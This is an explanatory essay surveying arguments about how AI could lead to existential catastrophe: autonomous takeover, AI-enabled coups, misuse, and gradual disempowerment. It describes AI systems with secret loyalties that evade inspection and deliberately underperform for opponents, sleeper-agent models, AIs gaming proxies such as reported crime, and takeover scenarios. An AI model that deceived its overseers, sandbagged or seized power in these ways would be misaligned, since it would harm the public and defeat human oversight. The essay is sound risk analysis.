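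An AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade commanders not to fight. Steckler commanded one of the hundreds of companies in the US military and was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He writes that agents controlling the whole internet and the power grid could have disabled practically none of it. Soldiers operate and guard the equipment, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Even the drones now described as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them.

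The army could replace all this with autonomous weapons, but Steckler expects that to take a very long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. During the delay, people would learn more about the dangers of AI. He accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles but thinks it very unlikely to overcome them all.

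MIRI's essay offers the start of a reply, which is that an AI could prepare many different attempts at once and need only one to succeed. The disagreement is partly about how to combine probabilities. If a plan has five obstacles and an AI has an even chance of passing each, the plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If the AI has five separate plans and each has a 10% chance, at least one succeeds about 41% of the time. Steckler lists obstacles along a few routes, while MIRI assumes there are many routes. Neither calculation is quite right, because a failed attempt would alert people and make the next one harder.

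The stories also differ in how much they depend on an army. Steckler's evidence counts heavily against a swarm that captures today's weapons in a sudden attack. It counts less against the race ending, in which people build the robots themselves and the AI kills them with a disease. Carlsmith also notes that a misaligned AI could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. But this route is slower, which gives governments more time to notice. It also requires them to hand over a great deal to the AI, and Steckler's experience of military bureaucracy gives reason to doubt they would do so quickly.

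### Could an AI kill everyone?

A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the last step of the argument, which is whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would try to. Vermeer (2025) described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

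The team found that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

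Vermeer concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose for long enough, and kept operating after society had collapsed. His team's analysis suggests this would be difficult, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

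People who hold the power-seeking view would dispute the first requirement, that an AI must aim at extinction. MIRI argues that people could die as a side effect of an AI's construction projects. The last requirement, that the AI can manage without people, fits their scenarios well. In the race ending, the AI releases its weapons only after it has enough robots to meet this requirement, which no human dictator could meet.

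Another reply, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that once people have permanently lost control, extinction needs no special technology. An AI in power could order one part of the population to kill another, as human governments have done in many genocides, and it could take as long as it liked. Vermeer's isolated survivors would then be safe only until the AI looked for them. But this argument assumes the AI already rules, and Steckler's obstacles all come before that point. If an AI did get past them, Carlsmith would count the permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe even if the AI never killed anyone.

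## The case that people commanding AI are as great a danger

The obstacles Steckler describes would hinder an AI that had to take control of an army from its commanders. A head of state already commands an army and can order it to buy autonomous weapons, decide whose orders those weapons follow, and dismiss officers who object.

An existential catastrophe requires both the ability to cause it and a motive. Anyone who argues that autonomous AI would cause one has to explain how a machine would acquire the motive. People already have motives. Many want power over others, and a few have tried to bring about the end of the world. AI could give such people the ability just by doing as they asked, without being misaligned.

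In a human-AI system, people can supply the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith's estimate requires of the AI. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals or understanding of international politics, because its makers chose the target and gathered the intelligence. A government could use an AI with superhuman skill at hacking or propaganda in the same way, perhaps years before any AI could plan a takeover by itself. This danger would not depend on Carlsmith's third premise, that it is hard to build AI that does not seek power in unintended ways.

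A takeover directed by people instead requires that someone with access to the AI wants to use it this way, that the AI obeys, and that everyone else fails to stop them. People who direct AI also have to communicate, move money and make decisions at human speed, which gives investigators something to detect. These limits will loosen as AI takes over more of the planning, but the head start that human-directed takeover has over autonomous takeover will also shrink, because an AI that can plan a coup for its owner already meets most of Carlsmith's conditions.

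*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI misuse: small actors might use AI to cause destruction, and large actors might use it to seize power.

### Why a coup needs other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the idea of ruling through AI in detail. They note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely suffer even an attempt. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

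In a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explained why that expectation matters, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their own countrymen, so each tries to join whichever side will win. The plotters must therefore convince the army that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. Some plotters gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can defeat the rest this way if the others don't know what their colleagues think.

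An executive coup is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

Both kinds of plotter depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it handed power back to a more democratic one. The country could not function without the cooperation of people outside the army. If AI could do those people's work, their refusal would matter much less.

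### Three ways AI could remove that check

Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. According to the report, AI systems in April 2025 fell far short of these abilities, but AI that had them would make coups easier in three ways.

Leaders could acquire an AI workforce that obeys only one person or a small group. A human employee can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. If the president's orders conflict with the law, a military robot's response depends on how its makers trained it. They might train it to follow both without settling which comes first, in which case it would carry out some illegal orders. Even well-meaning designers would find this hard to settle, because authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and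 a robot may lack the information to judge. Commanders may also dislike a weapon that can overrule them. Forethought points out that today's military AI systems follow instructions and leave legal questions to their human operators.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AIs could tell them to build a hidden loyalty to himself into the next generation, which would then build it into the one after that. By the time an army inspected the weapons these AIs had designed, the loyalty might be several generations old, and the AIs that prepared the weapons for inspection would be helping him. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But Forethought describes the deception that models could be trained to carry out in 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

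Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Rising costs, government centralisation or a sudden acceleration in automated research might leave one project far ahead. Its executives could demand versions without safeguards and keep them from the public and their own staff. This part of the argument depends heavily on how the industry develops. Close competition like that of early 2026 makes a long lead less likely, though an executive could still deny his own employees access to the company's most powerful AI.

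Exclusive access to advanced AI, robots loyal to one leader, and AI with secret loyalties each make the others easier to achieve. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots into the army. An AI with a secret loyalty could give its master's opponents bad advice and deliberately underperform whenever they used it.

### A president's coup

Davidson described on the AXRP podcast how an executive coup might happen in the United States. Tension with China rises, and the US rushes to deploy military robots. The president says they should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics object that this would let him stage a coup, but he has many supporters and a record of punishing people who resist him, so he gets his way. He doesn't need AI that is secretly loyal to him or a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious.

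He then pays less and less attention to Congress and the courts. When crowds protest, he orders the robots to clear the streets, an order human soldiers might have refused. He probably avoids having people shot, since he benefits from appearing legitimate. Officials who defy him lose their jobs or go to prison, and AI takes over their work. Because he takes power gradually, historians might struggle to say which day the coup took place.

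Making a robot army loyal to the president might not be clearly illegal. Davidson thinks the Constitution was plainly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but the framers did not have robots in mind, and he is not confident that the text would rule this out. He also suggests that a coup could succeed if only a tenth of the robots were loyal to the president and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

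Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why other people would not use AI to stop him. Davidson answered that they could use it for analysis and advice, but could not install their own software on government-owned robots or give their AI the legal powers of a ministry. Equally good AI would therefore help the opposition much less than one might expect.

Steckler's account of military bureaucracy is a more serious difficulty. If armies take decades to replace their soldiers, human soldiers will be able to refuse the president's orders for that long, so his evidence counts against this kind of coup as much as against an AI takeover. Forethought expects military competition to speed up the change, but also describes a coup that needs no robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a president could monitor far more people and enforce neglected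 laws against his opponents. He could also replace the officials most likely to object, including those who run elections. He would not need soldiers' help, as long as they did not intervene.

### A company's coup

There are few historical cases to show whether a company could do the same. Davidson mentions the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic", but he knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to seize power. A manufacturer would have needed soldiers to operate its weapons, and the army also bought weapons from its competitors. An AI company might one day supply both the weapons and the AI systems that operate them, and it might have few or no competitors.

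Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, whom the US government appoints to run a single national AI project in 2030. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he has these AIs make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Other organisations test the systems rigorously but do not detect the loyalty, because his AI is so much more advanced than theirs. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks that the AI has helped to create. When the president threatens to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The chief executive of an AI company could take the same steps.

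Davidson acknowledged in the interview that such a plot could fail for technical reasons. The loyalty would have to survive tests that nobody had yet invented, because someone might examine a stored copy of the AI five years later with a better method and expose the scheme. Training records, or employees with good tools for analysing the AI, could also reveal it. A president who demanded loyal robots in public would not need to avoid detection. In August 2025, Davidson thought AI models were still too unreliable for anyone to get away with a secret plot.

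Building the same loyalty into military AI would be harder still. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than a company's general-purpose AI, to control hundreds of kinds of equipment. The company's AI would have to help design these systems so that the plotter could take control of them all, while military contractors reviewed the designs and security officers looked for Chinese sabotage. Davidson said this might be impossible. The company does have an advantage over a president, because it has exclusive access to its best AI from the beginning, while a president would have to intervene in its work to get that access.

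### Would the AI obey the plotter?

An AI that can deceive an army might also be deceiving its owner. Filan argued that this should discourage any sensible executive from using one to seize power. Even an executive who is 95% sure that the AI is loyal to him would be accepting a 5% chance of handing the world to a machine, when he already has a comfortable life.

Davidson was not convinced, because he thought it much easier to teach an AI to pass particular tests than to build one that can work out for itself how to pass tests it has never seen. A company could therefore teach its AI to fool outside inspectors and still trust its own, more sophisticated tests. He also thought that a company willing to release a powerful AI has already accepted some risk that it is misaligned, and that adding a secret loyalty might not increase this risk very much. But he conceded that plotters would need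 to spread the AI through the army faster than they otherwise would, which would give an executive worried about misalignment a reason to hold back.

Filan's objection applies less to the president's coup, because the president's robots need to recognise and follow his orders but do not need to be good at deception or strategy. Filan pointed out that the president would be using alignment itself, the technology that makes an AI do what a person wants. Davidson replied that the president might also go ahead if he wrongly believed the AI was aligned. He thinks progress on alignment makes a coup more likely mainly when people know about that progress.

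If a plotter unknowingly used deceptively misaligned AI, Forethought thinks his coup could succeed for a time, until the AI seized power for itself. The human-AI system would then have become autonomous AI, though the plotter would still have caused the disaster by giving the AI an army. MIRI would expect any ruler who relied on superintelligence to lose power to it.

### From a coup to permanent rule

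To become an existential catastrophe, a coup would have to lead to lasting domination of the world.

Forethought argues that rapid progress in AI could give one country overwhelming power over the others. A coup in the leading country, which it takes to be the United States now and possibly China later, could then give one person control of the world. Davidson thinks the United States would be unlikely to dominate other countries while power within it remained divided, because its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, and many of its citizens value trade and friendship with other countries. A dictator could force every company to charge foreign customers as much as they could pay. On this view, a coup would make the leading country more likely to seek domination.

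Some dictatorships ended because other countries brought them down. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar gave the examples of Nazi Germany, which its enemies conquered, and the Soviet Union, which its rivals outcompeted. A world government would have no rivals to bring it down. Several dictators might instead divide the world among themselves and have AI enforce the agreement forever, though Hadshar said it was unclear whether this was technically possible.

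No regime has ever been able to manage without its subjects, so the fall of earlier dictatorships is weaker evidence than usual about how long one that could would last. However, each of these conditions makes the whole sequence less likely. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a survey of scenarios for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin rates a stable totalitarian regime that takes over the world as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. He notes that totalitarian states are rare and considers a modest increase in authoritarianism more likely.

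### Power without a coup

Hadshar has since argued that a small group could gain this much power without overthrowing anyone. Her article *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an imaginary company, Apex AI. In 2029, its AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex secures three of the nine seats and provides the council's computer systems.

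In one scenario, AI companies generate most of the government's tax revenue by 2032, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology and subtly favour the company, predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the country, so the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it serves the national interest. By 2035, the executives could seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their AI systems draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options.

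The argument depends on people losing the bargaining power their work gives them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A small group with enough AI could carry out projects of that size without persuading anyone else to take part. Governments would also have less reason to look after their citizens. Healthy and educated people pay more tax, but a government funded by revenue from AI companies would not need their money. Political scientists have observed a similar "resource curse" in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

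Hadshar does not expect Americans to lose the vote, but she told Qureshi that parties might use biased AI systems to choose candidates who suited the technology companies. Most people would have no job and would vote for whoever offered the most generous payments. Many would be getting richer and would see little reason to complain. A few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believed.

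Hadshar accepts that the strongest argument against her is that almost everybody would lose from this arrangement, including many people who are powerful now. But she gives several reasons why the losers might fail to unite. Events could move too quickly for courts and legislatures to respond. People might mistake a permanent change for ordinary corruption, or be preoccupied with a war or with losing their jobs. The new elite could also buy off part of the old one. 80,000 Hours lists factors that make this outcome less likely. For example, progress might be slow enough for competitors to catch up, and AI might help ordinary citizens to organise.

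Whether anyone commands such a system depends on what the people at the top intend. The executives of Apex know what they want and use their AI to get it. In a milder version, each company might just pursue its own profits, without anyone planning the result. Hadshar worries more about the cases with deliberate, strategic actors, and thinks they are probably the ones we will face.

### Destruction by a small group

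Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or the AI use that power. He thinks that many people dismiss existential risk because they find a runaway AI implausible, and that this is a mistake because the danger would remain even if no AI ever escaped human control. He does not claim that runaway AI is unlikely, and he says that misuse is not his only worry.

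Nielsen's argument depends on whether there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nielsen says nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin. But nothing guarantees that there isn't one, and superintelligence might quickly find one that would have taken people centuries to discover.

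Nielsen doubts that anyone could keep the dangerous discoveries separate from the useful ones. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. An AI that understood nature deeply enough to cure diseases would know a great deal about causing them. Its developers could train it to refuse dangerous requests, but armies might want a version that complied, and other groups could remove the safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology.

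Few people want to end the world, but Nielsen's example of Aum Shinrikyo shows that a large organisation can try. The Japanese cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific training. It predicted a nuclear war that its members would survive as a chosen group. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders began trying to bring about the apocalypse themselves and set up programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons. Most members knew nothing of this. According to the historian Charles Townshend, the police found enough of one chemical agent to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

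Aum had the motive, some money and several capable scientists, but it fell far short of its aim. This suggests that lack of skill has been an important limit on such groups, and Nielsen worries that superintelligence would supply the skill. But Aum's members also made practical mistakes and attracted police attention, and an AI adviser might not have prevented either.

Davidson thinks an AI-enabled coup in the United States is roughly as likely as an AI takeover. He also ranks coups above terrorist attacks with biological weapons, though he told AXRP that he had not compared the two in depth. He reasoned that very few people want everyone to die, so society has to keep dangerous AI away from only a small number of people, and powerful people have every reason to help. Many people want more power, however, and some of them already control AI companies or governments.

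He also expects defenders to use AI to prepare for an attack. Nielsen calls this the best of the sceptical replies, and agrees that societies usually manage to solve the problems that new technologies create, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer by negotiating the Montreal Protocol. But this works only if dangers arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Some weapons are also much easier to build than to defend against, even when both sides have equally good technology.

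Nielsen does not always use "existential risk" to mean extinction. He uses it as shorthand that includes disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, on the grounds that these could lead to war and collapse. The RAND team pointed out that even an extremely deadly disease could leave survivors. A cult would have no robots to send after them, unlike the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Nielsen's case that small groups could cause an enormous catastrophe is therefore stronger than his case that they could cause one from which humanity would never recover.

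### War between powers that command AI

People might cause an existential catastrophe without wanting to rule the world or destroy it. Martin counts as misuse any disaster that results mainly from human decisions rather than from an AI that defies its operators. Of the kinds he considers, he regards war as the biggest threat, rating its severity as high and its plausibility as moderate.

In the story "60 Second War", the United States and China are in conflict over Taiwan and the development of advanced AI. Each builds new weapons because it fears the other will gain a decisive lead. The weapons include swarms of drones, biological agents and nuclear arms more advanced than today's. China then invades Taiwan, and the resulting war does more damage than a nuclear war would have. The AI systems on both sides do what their governments ask.

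Martin gives several reasons to take war seriously. New technologies have often done their greatest damage in wars. AI could speed up weapons development and make governments believe that whoever falls behind will lose everything. Automated systems might misjudge an enemy's actions or weaken nuclear deterrence. The path from using AI to vast destruction is also clearer in war than in the other kinds of misuse.

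He says his ratings reflect first impressions, not rigorous analysis. The 2019 survey of researchers that he started from is not much more reliable, since its respondents' median confidence in their own answers was two out of seven. Going by the medians, they gave about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other" scenarios together, and the rest to scenarios in which AI takes over.

The objection that few people want extinction is weak against this scenario. Both governments could want their people to survive and still arm because each expects the other to do so. Each would command its own AI systems but could not control how the other responded.

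## The case that institutions using AI could fail with no one in command

In the imagined war over Taiwan, two governments bring about a disaster that nobody chose. Some researchers think a whole society could do the same, even in peacetime. Companies, governments and AI systems would each do what made sense on their own terms, but the combined result would stop serving people. This could happen even if no AI rebelled and nobody tried to seize power.

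Such a society would be a human-AI system that no one commands, and a change of leader would hardly alter it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, calls this kind of system a "robust agent-agnostic process".

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contains the best-known early version of this idea. In the first part of his account, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". The second part concerns AIs that seek influence for themselves, so it belongs with autonomous AI. Christiano says failure will probably not look like the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

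Developers train an AI by scoring its behaviour, which works well when someone can measure the results soon afterwards. An AI can test thousands of messages to learn which persuade a man to vote for a candidate, but it cannot test in the same way whether electing her would bring about the kind of society he wants. Developers therefore use a measurable proxy for what they care about. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* gives the example of training an AI to get as much positive feedback as possible from its operator.

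Crime statistics show how a proxy can fail. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, 600 of them reported, and tells its policing AI to reduce the reported number. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and lower the reported number to 540. A longer report form, with a warning that the police rarely recover stolen goods, would prevent none, but if it discouraged enough victims to cut the reporting rate from 60% to 50%, the reported number would fall to 500. The AI therefore chooses the form. Burglars notice that the police are investigating fewer cases, and the next year they commit 1,200 burglaries. If victims now report only 35% of them, the reported number is 420. Reported burglary has fallen by 30% since the start, while actual burglary has risen by 20%.

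Officials could catch this, because insurers would see claims rise and the city could start asking residents how safe they feel. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But the survey is another proxy, and an AI that also influences the local news could improve the results by reassuring people. As the systems grow more complicated, officials need AI to identify which measurements to trust, and they can judge that AI only by more measurements. Any large reform would lower the scores of many systems, all of which are good at keeping their scores high. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

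Schools use grades and investors use profits as proxies because what they want is hard to measure, and the results are usually tolerable. A proxy causes serious harm only when it leaves out something people value, the easiest way to raise the score damages that thing, and the system is capable enough to push the score that far. A weak policing AI would only give the city a slightly misleading statistic.

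The AIs in Christiano's story are more than simple tools, a point made in the online discussion of his post under the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. They make plans and run companies and police forces. If one broke into journalists' computers to protect its score, Carlsmith would count that as power-seeking, and the case would start to look like autonomous AI. The damage in Christiano's story does not depend on such a break-in, because it comes from many systems meeting the targets people gave them.

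### Companies that trade with one another

Critch's 2021 story about a "production web" begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers discover that it can do most of their work. Companies that let it do so make deals faster than their competitors, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and eventually replaces chief executives.

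Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and electricity start to trade mainly with one another. Together with robotic factories, they can soon make everything they need without outside help. They retire their remaining workers on generous terms and sell the public plenty of goods at very low prices. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.

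By this time even the directors cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Lawyers struggle to prove harm, because competition law relies heavily on whether consumers are better off, and consumers have never had so many cheap goods. When people finally agree that something is wrong, nobody can shut the factories down, because they are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

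This economy stops serving human needs when the companies no longer need people as customers. A mine can sell ore to a steelworks, which sells beams to a builder, which builds the mine another processing plant. These orders can continue even if no person buys anything. But companies have owners, who would normally expect dividends and spend them on things people want. The story therefore ends in extinction only if the companies keep reinvesting their profits and the owners can't stop them. People could lose much of their influence over the economy well before that, and this outcome is easier to believe than extinction.

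Critch also wrote a faster version, the "flash economy", in which several AI systems become superintelligent within months. They divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves to avoid conflict, and each runs much of an industry. In the first year, many people get free housing and food. By the second year, any state that tries to slow down quickly falls behind. These AIs negotiate with one another and deliberately influence the news, so the flash economy is closer to an AI takeover than the production web is.

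Smaller versions of the problem require much less advanced technology. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) studied behaviour that arises when AI agents interact and that nobody could deduce from any one agent. In one scenario, agents trading power on an electricity grid might all move in the same direction and make prices unstable, or they might collude tacitly, keeping prices high without agreeing to. In another, agents in a welfare system produce an implicit form of social scoring. These are thought experiments, and Darius and colleagues say research on the subject is only beginning. The scenarios make it plausible that agents can cause harm together even when each does its job, but a regulator could still break up an overpriced electricity market.

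### What institutions need from people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that large institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. If machines become better or cheaper in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship, institutions would no longer need people. They argue that gradual improvements in AI could be enough to bring this about, even if AI systems make no coordinated attempt to gain power.

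| Institution | What it needs from people today | How this makes it serve them | What changes when AI takes over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers and customers | Companies have to pay wages and make things people will buy | People earn less, and companies sell more to other companies and to governments |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and consent | A government that neglects its people becomes poorer and weaker, and may face a revolt | AI companies provide the revenue, and machines do the policing and administration |
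| Culture | People who create, adopt and pass on ideas | Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to spread less | AI systems create and recommend much of what people read, watch and discuss |

People might try to use one institution to repair another. Suppose voters demand a law that protects human jobs. The companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising against it. Many voters get their news from AI systems that these companies run, and some regard an AI as a close friend. The government depends on the companies for a growing share of its revenue, so it weakens the law. More automation then gives the companies more money to spend on the next campaign. If people kept firm control of the state, they could tax the companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence over the economy, the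 state and culture at the same time, and so will be unable to use one to regain influence over the others.

Jedlička's critique of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), summarises the political result as a bureaucratic state that AI governs effectively but in which citizens have no democratic part. Jedlička adds that, in their most extreme version, Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm. Hadshar uses some of the same reasoning in her story of Apex AI, but there a small group deliberately gains the power that everyone else loses, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* nobody has to gain it. Executives and ministers may also be unable to compete with a rival whose AI makes the decisions.

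The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. Rulers have often treated people terribly while depending on their labour, most obviously under slavery and serfdom. Many governments also look after retired people, who do little paid work. But pensioners vote, and most have paid taxes and have working relatives. No government has yet governed a population in which hardly anyone's work was useful to it.

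### Many smaller harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, very large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less severe harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect can be irreversible.

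Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals hack household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

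Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that AI trading has already made unstable, and riots follow. AI errors that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. People do not know which information to trust, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's theory requires only a modest shock, because by then society has lost its ability to absorb one. The story doesn't illustrate this well, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better test would be an event that countries now survive regularly, such as the failure of a large bank. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to find out which warning signs would show that a society was close to the threshold.

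Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that keep running, and may even grow richer, while people lose influence over them. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society breaks down. Hackers, terrorists and governments that spy on their citizens deliberately cause many of the individual harms, though nobody directs the whole. Her scenario doesn't depend on AI that can replace people in almost every role.

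Chin combines the two ideas as gradual loss of control. Chin defines this as Kasirzadeh does, as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that ends with a critical event, but bases the detailed pathway on a scenario of gradual disempowerment, with AI replacing workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. Keeping the two apart is more useful, because they would look very different to the people living through them. Blackouts and bank failures are hard to miss, but a quiet loss of influence might show up in official statistics as economic growth.

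### What could make the damage permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points out that COVID-19 began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Grey and Segerie note that, according to earlier research, an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation may be possible but is extremely unlikely. If that is right, Kasirzadeh's route is more likely to lead to an enormous disaster than to an existential catastrophe.

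The quieter scenarios better explain why people's loss of influence would be permanent. People could hardly regain it by refusing to cooperate, as would also be true after an AI-enabled coup. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution.

People would also find it hard to go back to doing the work themselves. If AI had run a country's power stations for thirty years, few people would know how to operate them. Christiano adds that a state that stopped using AI would quickly fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Countries might have to stop together, and each would have a reason to cheat.

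But none of this makes the change permanent as long as AI systems still obey the people officially in charge. A legislature could require automated power stations to train human engineers, and a government that no longer needs its citizens could still give them money and a say in its decisions. The loss becomes irreversible only if nobody with the authority to change course is able and willing to use it, which depends partly on whether the AI systems people rely on come to rule them.

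### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

If AI becomes capable enough to replace a government's officials, it should also be capable enough to tell citizens what is happening to them. A trustworthy AI adviser could read laws that nobody else has time to read, point out manipulation, and estimate what a country would be like in twenty years. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which people fail to notice the danger.

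In Christiano's scenario, if developers train AI advisers to earn good ratings from their users, the advisers may learn to be reassuring. Investors might then believe their money was changing the world because everyone and everything around them gave them that impression. These advisers would not be aligned in the relevant sense, although their users would probably think they were.

Even honest advisers might not be enough, because each would be advising a person or company that could not solve the problem alone. In a hypothetical town with twenty companies, any company that replaces its staff with AI saves $10 million, but its former employees spend less, which costs each of the twenty companies $1 million. A company that automates is therefore $9 million better off, whatever the others do. If all twenty automate, each saves $10 million but loses $20 million, yet every manager's adviser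 could explain this accurately and still recommend automation.

The companies would do better with an enforceable agreement, and AI could help draft it and check that everyone kept to it. This is the most hopeful part of the objection, because failures to cooperate often happen when agreements are hard to negotiate and cheating is hard to detect. Towns can also pass laws. Rival countries have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, though they have kept some treaties.

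People would also need to agree on when to act. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people could lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own goals, without any clear moment when this happens. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how AI might erode agency over time. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that public judgement has already deteriorated too far for society to recognise the problem or coordinate a response. The post questions the assumption, made in the theory of gradual disempowerment, that institutions serve people reasonably well today. If that assumption is wrong, people have less time and weaker means of correcting the problem than the theory suggests.

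### Would people fight back?

Sceptics expect voters, owners and regulators to react long before people lose control. Jedlička makes this case against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that the feedback in their scenarios only makes matters worse, while real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses change. In his view, their scenarios include no meaningful opposition to the slide towards catastrophe.

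Jedlička gives many examples of opposition to new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television. Activists have gone on hunger strike against the development of advanced AI, and others have tried to corrupt companies' training data. Jedlička thinks this resistance could grow, because AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

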